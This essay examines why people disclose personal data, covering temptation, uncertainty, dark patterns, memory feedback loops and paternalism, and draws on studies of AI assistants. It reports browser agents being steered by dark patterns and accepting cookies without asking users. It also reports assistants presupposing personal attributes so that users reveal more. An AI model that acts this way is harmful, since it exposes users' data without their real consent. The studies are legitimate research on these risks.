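*Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (Acquisti, 2004) argued that it is unrealistic to expect people to be fully rational about privacy when they shop online. Acquisti thought that models of self-control problems described their decisions better. People in these models are present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to whatever happens now.

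Economists often model present bias by multiplying the value of everything that isn't immediate by the same fraction. Suppose a shopper values a discount at 6, would give up 10 to avoid the nuisance that later follows from disclosing her phone number, and halves the value of everything in the future. A week before she shops, both are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans to withhold her phone number. At the checkout the discount is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and discloses it. The same bias can explain why she never gets round to changing a privacy setting, because the tedium is immediate and the benefit comes later.

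Only some people foresee that they will give in to temptation. Economists call these people "sophisticated" and expect them to pay for ways to restrict their later choices. A gambler restricts his by leaving his credit cards at home before going to a casino. An instruction to an assistant could serve the same purpose and takes almost no effort to give. If temptation explains a user's disclosures, the assistant should follow what she decided beforehand.

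An assistant filling in a form on its own isn't tempted by a discount, but the user may be if it interrupts her to say that she can save $10 by sharing her phone number now. If she is prone to temptation, the assistant would do better to ask her before any offer appears which kinds of discount would justify sharing it.

Evidence of present bias would not show that a disclosure was a mistake. The shopper in the example might have needed the money that day. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) list self-control problems and social norms such as fairness among the influences on privacy decisions, but warn that finding them would not necessarily mean that people choose against their own interests.

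Cofone doubts that temptation is the main explanation. People who are dieting or giving up smoking often break promises to themselves, but he thinks social media users rarely promise themselves to stop sharing personal information. Their complaints are mostly that companies used the information in ways they didn't expect. He admits that this is casual observation, and it would miss people who are tempted but don't realise it.

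### Uncertainty about harm

Cofone himself attributes such disclosure to uncertainty. He relies on a result from economics showing that an unknown risk can lead a perfectly consistent person to the same reversals that temptation causes in other people.

If a promised payment V has a known and constant risk λ of disappearing in each period, it is worth V × e^(−λT) when the wait is T periods. Each further period of waiting reduces its value by the same proportion, so delaying two payments equally never changes which one a person prefers.

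An unknown risk can make people seem to lose patience when money is available at once, even if they are only allowing for the risk. In a simplified version of Cofone's example, a man offers a woman $100 today or $150 in a year. She thinks there is a 40% chance that he is already in financial trouble and will go bankrupt within three months, and that otherwise he is safe. The later payment is worth $90 to her on average, so she takes the $100. If he instead offers her $100 in three months or $150 in fifteen months, the same bankruptcy would wipe out both payments. They are worth $60 and $90 on average, so she prefers to wait. If he is still solvent after three months, she will still want to wait.

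The inference from payments to privacy is less secure. Cofone argues that the trouble of changing a setting is certain and immediate while a data breach is vague, so people give the breach less weight than they would if they knew how likely it was. Some people surely do, but a person who can't estimate a danger might just as easily overestimate it and refuse to share anything, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why people disclose.

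If people disclose because they lack information, then giving them information should change what they do. Cofone cites experiments in which people chose shopping sites with better privacy protection, and sometimes paid more, once that protection was easy to see. He argues that this is evidence against temptation, because tempted people already know the risks. But someone can be tempted by a discount and also misinformed about the privacy risks of accepting it. The experiments also fit the simpler explanation that shoppers hadn't noticed the difference between the sites.

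### Paying to wait or to decide

Cofone designed his experiment to separate temptation from uncertainty. People who are tempted should pay to commit early, people who are uncertain should pay to decide later, and people who are unaware of either problem should take the larger amount.

He recruited 357 Americans for a short online survey about coffee and offered them a $5 Starbucks voucher, or $7 if they let the researchers publish their name and favourite drink on a website. They could choose at once or wait about a week for an email describing the website. In the control group, waiting did not change the amounts. A second group lost $1 by waiting, and a third lost $1 by deciding at once.

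| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose publication at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 30 (25%) | 63 (53%) | 26 (22%) |
| $1 charge for waiting (118) | 24 (20%) | 77 (65%) | 17 (14%) |
| $1 charge for deciding at once (120) | 12 (10%) | 35 (29%) | 73 (61%) |

Charging people to wait reduced the share who waited from 22% to 14%, which could have been chance (p = 0.14). Charging them to decide at once raised the share who waited to 61% and cut the share who locked in privacy from 25% to 10%, and both changes were unlikely to be chance. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty is therefore the main reason they give up privacy.

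Another explanation is that many participants in the third group may have waited largely for the extra dollar. Anyone who waited could have $5 or $7 instead of $4 or $6, so even a participant with no interest in the website or in keeping her options open would have done better to wait.

The difference between the two charges' effects is also smaller than it looks. Only 22% of the control group waited, so the charge on waiting had few people to discourage. That charge lowered the share who waited by about a third, while the charge on deciding at once lowered the share who did so by about half.

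The choices of people who actually paid are a more direct test, but there were few of them. Seventeen gave up $1 to wait and twelve gave up $1 to lock in privacy, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Another 35 gave up $1 to choose publication at once, although they could have had the same publication and $7 by waiting. They can't have been guarding against a temptation to disclose. Most likely they wanted to finish the survey sooner, and some of the twelve may have too. Counting those who chose privacy and those who chose publication, 39% of the people who could pay to decide at once did so, compared with 14% of those who could pay to wait.

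Participants also had little temptation to resist. All the vouchers arrived about two weeks after the survey, which Cofone arranged to keep temptation low in the first choice, and even people who postponed the decision made it before their vouchers came. But someone who doesn't expect to be tempted later has no reason to commit in advance, so a lack of interest in commitment here is weak evidence of what happens when a discount appears at the checkout. A name and a favourite coffee are also fairly harmless to disclose, so people may have had few risks to be uncertain about.

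The experiment therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right. Cofone accepts that other biases may also contribute, and that people may be tempted to use an app even if they aren't tempted to disclose their data to it. An assistant still has good reasons to let users change their instructions, but this experiment adds little to those reasons.

If uncertainty is the explanation, the assistant should keep disclosures reversible. It could give a shop a forwarding email address that the user can switch off, or grant access to her calendar for only one task. Cofone supports the right to be forgotten, a legal right to have some personal data removed, because it lets people revise a disclosure once they understand the risk. He would extend it from search engines to what language models produce when someone enters a person's name. But many disclosures can't be undone. A manager who has read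 about an employee's diagnosis won't forget it, so the assistant can keep the employee's choice open only by not telling the manager yet.

### Not noticing

Users are more likely to overlook private details in a message when an assistant writes it, because they never had to decide which details to include. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) give a revised account of their early experiment on AI agents, in which 300 Americans compared their own message with an agent's.

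Each participant wrote a message for one of six situations, such as telling their mother about work or helping a friend prepare for a job interview. They then read a version written by an agent that had access to invented emails, notes and calendars. In the job interview case, the agent told the friend that a rival candidate felt overwhelmed and that the rival's father had recently been in hospital. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had said which version they preferred. They picked situations in which the agent's draft contained every sensitive detail they had listed beforehand, so the experiment tests whether people notice leaks but can't show how often agents leak. The models that wrote the drafts, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

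Participants rated the details only after choosing, once the researchers had explained the privacy norms. On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they rated harmful, and the versions they chose disclosed 38.4% or 55.0%. For people who liked both versions, the lower figure uses their own draft and the higher one uses the agent's. Zhang and colleagues think the higher figure is closer to real use, because an agent would normally send its own draft unless the user objected.

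The first version of the study sorted participants into four profiles, including "Privacy Advocate", "Human Proponent" and "AI Optimist". The revised version replaces these with six patterns of behaviour, which cover all but four participants.

| What participants did | People | Rated a detail harmful afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own draft and gave privacy as a reason | 85 | Yes |
| Kept their own draft, often because it sounded like them | 38 | Yes |
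| Kept their own draft, often because it sounded like them | 22 | No |
| Preferred the agent's draft or liked both, often because it was useful | 64 | Yes |
| Preferred the agent's draft or liked both, often because it was useful | 58 | No |
| Had already put the harmful details in their own draft | 29 | Yes |

The two higher averages are hard to reconcile with the sizes of these groups. The study defines leakage as zero for anyone who rated nothing harmful. The people who kept their own drafts leaked no more than before, and the 29 in the last row had already disclosed the same details themselves. Apart from the four unclassified people, only the 64 who favoured the agent's draft and then rated something in it harmful could have raised the average. Given the rates reported for them, the overall averages should be roughly 29% and 35%. The published figures would fit much better if the 58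 people who favoured the agent's draft and saw no harm in it had been counted as leaking everything. Even using the lower averages, harmful disclosure about doubled.

No single explanation seems to cover everyone in these groups. The 58 who accepted the agent's draft and saw no harm in it look indifferent, at least about those details. The 64 fit the last explanation best, because they changed their assessment once the researchers pointed the details out. Zhang and colleagues compare the behaviour of the 29 to the usual privacy paradox. But nobody offered these people a reward for disclosing, so temptation is an unlikely cause. Some of them may not have thought about privacy while writing.

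Only 85 of the 300 participants rejected the agent's draft for privacy reasons. Another 60 rejected it for other reasons, often its tone, and might have accepted the same leaks from an agent that imitated their style better. Yet 63.7% of participants said they would rather review an agent's message than let it send automatically, so many of the people who wanted to check the draft were poor at spotting what they would later call harmful.

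The experiment may understate the problem, because participants wrote their own message first and had time to think about what belonged in it. People who delegate a reply don't get that time. But the experiment didn't measure what participants looked at, so some of the 64 may have read the sensitive detail and seen no problem with it until the researchers described the norm. An assistant that only highlighted the detail might not have changed their minds.

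Research on other tasks suggests that the problem is not specific to privacy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. The experiment supports the view that people can review an agent's work and still approve something they would reject if they understood it. It does not replicate the privacy study, however, because a programming defect is a mistake whatever the user prefers.

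### What approval of a draft shows

A user who approves an agent's draft shows that she was content to send the message as a whole. Her approval is good evidence that she liked its tone and found it useful, which participants often gave as their reasons for favouring a draft. But it is weak evidence that she accepts any particular detail, especially if the draft is long or she approved it within seconds.

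The assistant can get better evidence of what a user wants by naming the detail and the person who will see it. Before sending the message about the job interview, it could tell the user that the draft mentions the other candidate's father being in hospital and ask whether to leave that in. If she keeps it, she has at least chosen to share it. The question should describe the disclosure without calling it harmful, because a warning could push her towards an answer that doesn't reflect her own view. The assistant should ask about only some details, since a user who has to confirm every one will soon stop reading the questions.

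Zhang and colleagues found that participants tended to rate sharing other people's information as less harmful than sharing their own, so even a considered answer is a poor guide to the other candidate's interests.

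## How interface design produces convenient choices

A user may miss an optional field because she is in a hurry, or because the form's designer wanted her to miss it. In the second case, her choices partly reflect the designer's interests, and an assistant that learns from them will keep serving those interests when it fills in forms for her.

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people to a choice they would not otherwise make, usually to the designer's benefit. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) also requires the steering to be intentional, which excludes forms that are merely confusing. Intent matters for assigning blame, but it matters much less to an assistant trying to work out what someone wants, because a carelessly misplaced refuse button distorts the record of that person's choices as badly as a deliberately misplaced one.

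### Five designs that affect privacy

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) used software to check about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on roughly 11% of them. The software looked only at text, so it will have missed tricks that depend on colour or layout. Many of the designs it found, such as false countdown timers, are meant to sell things. Five other designs matter more when the aim is to collect personal data.

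| Design | Example | What a record of the choice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | A box agreeing to marketing is ticked when the form opens | Whether she noticed it |
| Hidden refusal | "Accept all" is a large button, and refusing is behind "More options" | Whether she knew she could refuse |
| Repeated asking | An app requests her contacts every week until she agrees | How often she had already refused |
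| Shaming text | The refuse button reads "No, I don't care about my safety" | Whether she agreed only to avoid saying so |
| Extra steps | Accepting takes one click and refusing takes four | Whether she started to refuse and gave up |

Cuvin and colleagues adapt the categories that Mathur's team used, classing a pre-ticked box as "sneaking", shaming text as "misdirection" and extra steps as "obstruction". Repeated asking doesn't fit easily into the scheme. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its tests because it has no definite appearance on the screen, so the experiments with AI agents provide very little evidence about it.

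Companies also use extra steps to deter people who want to see or remove data they already hold. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) examines how data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, handle such requests. It describes "privacy mazes", which send people through several screens without an overview of the process. Another tactic is a page titled "California Privacy Rights" that omits some of the ways to submit a request, so that people stop looking.

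### Experiments on people

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz surveyed about 2,000 American adults about privacy. They then told participants that their answers showed strong concern about privacy and that they would be enrolled in a data protection plan, with a monthly fee after a free period. One group could accept or decline on a single screen. A second group saw a mild dark pattern that let them accept, which was marked as recommended, or look at "other options". Those who kept declining had to select a statement that they didn't want to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version that added screens of warnings, countdowns that delayed refusal and a confusingly worded final question.

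On the plain screen, 11.3% of people accepted. The mild version raised this to 25.8% and the aggressive one to 41.9%. Charging a higher price made little difference. The aggressive version also annoyed people, but the mild one largely didn't, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to prefer the mild version. When Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tricks separately, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective. Guo and colleagues note that the study also found less educated people were more susceptible.

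Nobody in this experiment gave up personal data by accepting the plan, because it was presented as a way to protect that data. The best evidence on disclosure itself comes from cookie banners, where researchers can change the design and count what visitors choose.

Utz and colleagues, in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), varied the cookie banner on a German shopping website and observed more than 80,000 visitors. Highlighting or preselecting the accept option had a large effect on visitors' choices. When visitors had to tick a box themselves for each purpose, fewer than one in a thousand agreed to third-party cookies. Most people ignore banners if they can, and ignoring this one counted as refusing, so the low figure reflects inattention as well as opposition to tracking. Inattention also increases tracking when tracking is the default.

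Nouwens and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), showed 40 people different consent pop-ups as they browsed. Removing the refuse button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but *Designing Consent*, the field experiment on cookie banners, similarly found that placing an option behind extra clicks shifts users strongly towards alternatives that are easier to reach.

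### How much of the convenience is design

These results allow a rough estimate of how many convenient choices the interface design causes. If dark patterns never put off anyone who would have accepted a plain offer, then 56% of the people who accepted under the mild design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment would have declined on the plain screen (14.5 of 25.8 percentage points). Under the aggressive design, the share is 73%.

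For cookies, manipulation accounts for a smaller share of acceptances. In *Designing Consent*, more than half of users accepted everything without any manipulation, so even if a manipulative banner got every visitor to accept, fewer than half of those acceptances would be due to the manipulation. Nouwens and colleagues' result gives a lower limit, because an increase of 22 percentage points must make up at least 22% of all acceptances. Combining two such different studies is crude, but it suggests that hiding the refuse button produces roughly a fifth to a half of the acceptances on banners that hide it.

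Dark patterns can account for most of the people who accept something unpopular, but only a minority of those who accept something that many people tolerate anyway. An assistant therefore can't treat every past click as equally reliable evidence of what a user wants.

Interface design also leaves a lot of disclosure unexplained. *Evaluating browser based cookie settings*, a report by the Behavioural Insights Team for the British government, found that people differ widely in how comfortable they are with sharing data, and concluded that most should accept cookies or customise their settings. The worried Americans who uploaded test results to chatbots did not need a hidden refuse button to make them do so.

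### What the law does with such consent

Some of these clicks also don't count as valid consent in law. In the European Union, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the online lottery company Planet49 that a pre-ticked box doesn't meet that standard. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms, except for practices that data protection law already covers. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal on machine-readable consent would also require websites to let users refuse in one click and to wait six months before asking again.

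California's privacy law does not count agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent, and its regulations require that refusing be as easy as accepting. The state's privacy agency brought a case against Honda partly because the company's cookie tool took two steps to refuse cookies and one to accept them. Honda agreed in March 2025 to pay $632,500 to settle the case.

The Federal Trade Commission's power over interface design is less direct, because it usually has to argue case by case that a design is unfair or deceptive. Its $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon in September 2025 concerned Amazon Prime subscriptions rather than personal data.

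These rules determine when a company may rely on a click. An assistant estimating what its user wants can be stricter than a court, because it loses only a little evidence by ignoring a doubtful click.

### When an agent does the clicking

An assistant that operates a browser for its user faces the same screens. In the early experiments, it was usually much worse than people at resisting them, even though it doesn't get bored.

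Cuvin and colleagues built 600 web tasks containing dark patterns and copied another 100 from real websites. The patterns led agents to an unwanted result in 60% to 79% of the built tasks and 55% to 71% of the real ones, depending on the agent. For people, the rates were 31% of attempts at the built tasks and 33% at the real ones. When the patterns were removed from the built tasks, the agents completed nearly all of them and never produced the unwanted result.

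Recognising a trick didn't always stop an agent from falling for it. One agent in Cuvin and colleagues' tests had to say whether it opposed "not allowing" a company to pass on personal information. It identified the double negative as deceptive and decided to refuse sharing, but then answered yes, which gave the company permission to share the information.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee et al., 2025) tested six agents on mock websites with one dark pattern at a time. The agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 12% to 72%. The agents that were best at completing tasks were the most vulnerable. But the researchers also watched 50 runs in which weaker agents avoided the pattern and failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck or stopped before the pattern could work.

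Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to dark patterns. In one family of models, the patterns worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest model and 73.7% of the time on the largest. Differences in capability may partly explain this, because the smallest model completed only 12% of its tasks, and an agent has to reach the checkout before it can be steered into buying unwanted insurance there.

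More recent results are better for capable models. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the best product in nine mock marketplaces. The agents bought it 78.6% of the time when the marketplaces' steering was off and 17.3% of the time when it was on. But on the general shopping site, the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, bought the best product under steering 52% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 90% when it reasoned at length. Much older models almost never did. When the catalogue grew to 2,112 products, even GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and in all 50 attempts it bought something from the first of 88 pages of results.

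These were shopping tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about privacy. Li and colleagues also tested each kind of steering separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, and sponsored placement lowered its success the most. Preselected extras and added effort, which most resemble a pre-ticked box and a hidden refusal, each lowered it by at most ten points. This is only mildly encouraging, because an agent looking for the cheapest laptop can check its choice against a clear goal, while an agent booking a dentist appointment may have no goal that covers cookies.

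Guo and colleagues' experiment is closer to the privacy case. They inserted dark patterns into 55 real websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided shaming text more than 85% of the time. They were similarly good at ignoring fake signs of popularity, which had steered most of Cuvin and colleagues' agents in about nine tasks out of ten. The results for this one trick differ so much that the percentages probably depend heavily on how researchers build each pattern. An agent's failure rate in one study therefore poorly predicts what it will do on a particular website.

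### Agents and cookie banners

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models, all now old, ten times on each of several cookie banners. When the banner sat at the bottom of the page and could be ignored, GPT-4o never accepted it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted it every time. When the banner blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted in eight attempts and the others in all ten. No model accepted a third banner that looked like a scam, with lurid language and a claim that 97.3% of users chose "full activation".

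Commercial agents handle these banners differently. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) examined eight agents and reported vulnerabilities to their developers, some of whom replied that they didn't consider the problems a concern. Secure Privacy, which sells privacy software, summarises how the eight handled cookies. Claude Computer Use and ChatGPT Agent accepted all cookies when a banner blocked the page. Browser Use accepted cookies on every test page through a bundled extension. Perplexity Comet removed the banner before it appeared, so it expressed no choice. Only Google's Project Mariner stopped to ask the user, and only two agents refused by default in any of the tests. The developers may have changed these behaviours since.

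*Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) defines invisible consent as agreement that an agent gives without the user having a real chance to notice or intervene. A website that receives the agent's click may record it as the user's choice. If the agent later infers the user's preferences from the history of these clicks, it will count its own mistakes as the user's choices.

### Defences

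Warning an agent about dark patterns helps only a little. In Ersoy and colleagues' tests, agents still fell for a pattern 43% of the time when their instructions named it and explained how to avoid it. Cuvin and colleagues did better with a second model that inspected each page and pointed out suspicious elements. This reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 28.6%, compared with 12% for a general warning, but agents sometimes ignored the second model's findings.

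A stricter approach is to stop the agent from clicking until a checker approves. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained such a checker and penalised it up to ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for blocking a harmless one. Without a checker, the most easily deceived of their three agents fell for 23.5% of the deceptions and completed 43.5% of its tasks. With the larger of two checkers, it fell for 1.5% and completed 58%. With the smaller one, it fell for none but completed only 35.5%, because the checker also blocked clicks the tasks needed.

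Li and colleagues had the agent define the user's objective before browsing and verify its choice before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large catalogue from 0% to 80%, but it did little for a smaller model, which reached only 4.2% on the ordinary tasks. A user's instruction about her phone number would be a good objective for a similar privacy procedure. The agent could list what it may share before opening the dentist's website, then compare the completed form with that list.

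The agent could also leave the choice to the user, but *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that asking for consent to every decision would probably fail, because people have already learned from cookie banners to click without reading. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes that an agent make routine consent choices based on the user's profile, keep its reasoning open to review, and refer only unclear or risky cases to the user. This division of work is sensible, provided the profile isn't based on the user's clicks on those same banners.

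### What chatbots ask their own users

The companies that build assistants also design their consent screens. When Anthropic introduced training on consumers' chats in August 2025, existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms and a smaller training switch that was already on. ChatGPT has had a comparable switch in its settings, also on by default for personal accounts. A user who pressed "Accept" may have been happy to contribute their chats, or may only have wanted to return to them.

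Leaving memory switched on is just as hard to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, people who thought that memory ended with the conversation tried to control what the system stored by starting a new chat, but this didn't work as they thought.

A third choice is whether to accept tracking, which many people may not expect in a chatbot. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine chatbot services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* and found at least one outside advertising or tracking service in each. Six of the nine websites sent outside companies parts of conversations, such as titles, prompts or screenshots. Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. Accepting cookies on a chatbot site can therefore affect who learns what someone asked about their health, whereas on a news site it mostly reveals what they read.

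### How memory draws out more disclosure

An assistant can also lead users to disclose information for convenience without showing them a misleading screen. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) reports a simulation of 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, occupation and health insurance, taken from one respondent to an American census survey. A language model played each user in 80 conversations with an assistant. The assistant could read summaries of earlier conversations in one version but not in the other, though the system kept the same kind of summaries in both. The researchers then had a model infer the users' attributes from the full record.

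Across four assistant models, it correctly inferred an average of 59% of the attributes when the assistant used memory and 53% when the assistant didn't, with more weight given to attributes that reveal something the others don't. Most of what the record exposed therefore didn't depend on memory, and some correct answers would have been easy guesses. But the gap generally grew over time, even though users wrote fewer words to an assistant with memory.

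Kaneko and colleagues trace the gap to a feedback loop. A user mentions changing shifts while asking about something else, and the summary records it. In a later conversation, the assistant gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user goes along with this and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary and gives the assistant something more specific to assume.

The timing supports this explanation. Users disclosed at the same rate in both versions during the first conversation, when there was nothing to remember, and in the opening message of later conversations. The rates differed only after the assistant had replied in those later conversations. From then on, users gave the value of an attribute in 18.5% of messages when the assistant had memory and 12.1% when it didn't.

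The researchers also edited the assistant's replies for ten conversations to remove every mention of some attributes. Users later disclosed those attributes less often, and the reduction was about twice what the researchers would have expected if each mention by the assistant affected only the user's next message. Each confirmation by the assistant seems to make users more likely to mention the attribute again, which makes further confirmations more likely.

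To weaken the loop, the researchers told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. The assistant could still use the user's earlier requests and preferences. The table compares this instruction with two ways of removing personal details from the text, averaged over the two models on which the researchers tried all three methods. Another model scored the replies out of five, and the coherence score measures how well they followed from earlier conversations.

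| Version | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies mentioning an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Memory, users' messages anonymised | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Memory, stored summaries anonymised | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Memory, with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

The instruction removed the extra exposure and kept most of memory's usefulness. Anonymising the text exposed slightly less, but the assistant lost much of its ability to carry on from earlier conversations. In one of four tests with stronger models reading the record, the instruction's reduction in exposure could have been chance.

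Simulated users may be more agreeable than real ones, and these were told never to contradict their profiles. Kaneko and colleagues therefore ran a pilot with eight people. Each had 30 conversations about their own lives, and the assistant's memory switched on or off every five conversations. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes directly. For all eight participants, more attributes first became inferable while memory was on than while it was off. Seven had at least one attribute correctly inferred that they didn't remember stating. The pilot suggests that the effect isn't limited to simulations, but it was too small to estimate the effect's size.

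### What a prompted disclosure is worth

When an assistant presupposes a fact about a user and the user doesn't object, that silence is very weak evidence that the user wanted to share it. In the pilot, people left about 80% of the assistant's mentions uncorrected. Correcting a wrong assumption takes effort and reveals the right answer, so letting it pass is the convenient choice, like leaving a pre-ticked box ticked.

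A user's confirmation is better evidence, but mainly that the assistant guessed correctly. If a user agrees that she works nights, she probably does. Her reply doesn't show that she would have mentioned it unprompted, or that she wants her assistant to store it or tell a dentist. An assistant that treats the reply as a new sign of openness is counting its own earlier guess as evidence. An acceptance also means little when refusing is tedious, as it was for the invented users who faced four steps to refuse.

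The assistant should therefore record who raised a fact first and give weight to disclosures that the user volunteered. This is hard to do reliably. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, the summaries sometimes included the assistant's own uncorrected guesses, despite an instruction to record only what the user had said. A developer would do better to have software label each message's author than to rely on the model to track who said what.

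In simulations where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance were more likely than others to decline to discuss insurance. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess that the user was uninsured. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 41% for uninsured users but fell from 90% to 71% for insured users. When a user says she would rather not talk about her insurance, the assistant should store that as an instruction to stop raising the subject, without adding a guess about her reason.

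## When protecting a user from their own choices is paternalism

An assistant has reason to discount some of a user's choices because of hidden refuse buttons, the user's haste and its own guesses. But each time it does so, it reopens a decision she may think she has already made. If it leaves her phone number off a dentist's form because it expects her to regret sharing it, she can reasonably object that the number is hers to give away.

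She objects that the assistant is being paternalistic. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on paternalism, sets three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. Someone must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise serve that person's interests or values.

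Under these conditions, much privacy protection is not paternalism. An assistant that refuses to pass on a coworker's diagnosis is protecting the coworker, so its refusal does not meet the third condition. An assistant that withholds the user's phone number at her request has her consent.

Seana Shiffrin, an American legal philosopher, proposed a broader definition in 2000. On her account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think their own judgement is better. They can do this without taking away any of the person's options. An assistant would be paternalistic in this sense if it mentioned the dentist's discount only in passing because it expected the user to choose badly, even though she could still claim it.

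### Mistaken choices and foolish ones

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). A soft paternalist interferes only when a person's choice is substantially involuntary, for example because she has misunderstood it, or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. A hard paternalist also protects competent adults from choices they make knowingly and freely.

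John Stuart Mill's example in *On Liberty* (1859) shows why soft paternalism is much easier to accept than hard paternalism. A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill would generally let him. A user who enters her date of birth because she wrongly thinks the field is required is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. An assistant should tell her that the field is optional and then let her decide whether to fill it in.

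Whether protecting a user is paternalistic also depends on whether the assistant helps her reach her own goals or overrides them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares such help to a satellite navigation system, which suggests a route but leaves the destination to the driver. Unticking a marketing consent box for someone who hates sales calls is help of this kind. But if a user knows exactly how a business will use her phone number and prefers the discount it offers in exchange, an assistant that withholds the number is replacing her ranking of money and privacy with its own.

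Thaler and Sunstein's test is hard to apply to a user who has no settled judgement. If she is torn over a small discount, she might approve of whatever the assistant did, in which case her approval can't justify one default over the other.

### What it takes to respect a choice

People who agree that an assistant should respect autonomy can disagree about which choices deserve respect. On one account, a choice is autonomous when the person understands and endorses it. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), require that she act intentionally, with understanding and free from controlling influences. Dworkin adds the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and accept or try to change them. A user who clicked "Accept all" without knowing she could refuse did not choose autonomously by this standard, so an assistant can set her click aside without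 disrespecting her.

On the rival account, others should respect any choice a user makes without being forced or deceived, however little the user thought about it. People who hold this view worry about who gets to judge whether the user understood. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies in full, so a strict test of understanding would disqualify almost every online choice. An assistant's developer could also use such a test to overrule users whenever it liked.

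Feinberg takes a middle position between these accounts by asking whether a choice is "voluntary enough" for what is at stake. The riskier and less reversible the choice, the more understanding he requires. A user would need to understand much more to send an employer a psychiatric history than to give a dentist a phone number. This fits how people treat one another, since a friend who would post most letters without comment might ask a question before posting a resignation. The assistant must still assess the risk, and people disagree about that too.

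### Five ways to handle the phone number

Suppose the dental practice offers £10 off to patients who give a phone number. The assistant could enter the number silently, enter it and tell the user, ask her once, leave it out but make it easy to add, or refuse to enter it. Whether any of these is paternalistic depends on whether she has told the assistant not to give businesses her number unless they need it, has said only that she cares about privacy, or is now telling it to "just do it".

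| Response | After her instruction | After a general remark | After "just do it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share silently | Disobedient, and paternalistic if done for her benefit | Paternalistic if the silence is meant to spare her worry | Not paternalistic if she meant the number |
| Share and say so | Disobedient, and paternalistic if done for her benefit | Usually not paternalistic | Not paternalistic if she meant the number |
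| Ask once | Not paternalistic if she didn't know about the discount | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense if her meaning was clear |
| Withhold, with an easy override | Obedient | A nudge | Paternalistic if she meant the number |
| Refuse | Paternalistic once she withdraws the instruction | Hard paternalism if she understands the offer | Hard paternalism if she understands the offer |

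Silent sharing meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism if the assistant overrides her instruction because it thinks she would be better off with £10. The good it imposes on her is money instead of privacy. An assistant that is only copying her habits isn't being paternalistic in this way, but it still ignores what she said. If she has made only a general remark, sharing doesn't contradict her, but keeping it from her can still be paternalistic. Doctors who hid a diagnosis to avoid upsetting the patient are a standard example, and an assistant that conceals a disclosure so that she won't worry is doing something similar on a small scale.

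If the assistant tells her afterwards, it is no longer hiding the disclosure, but the practice already has her number. This works for disclosures she can undo, such as a forwarding address she can switch off. With a permanent phone number, she finds out too late to decide whether to share it.

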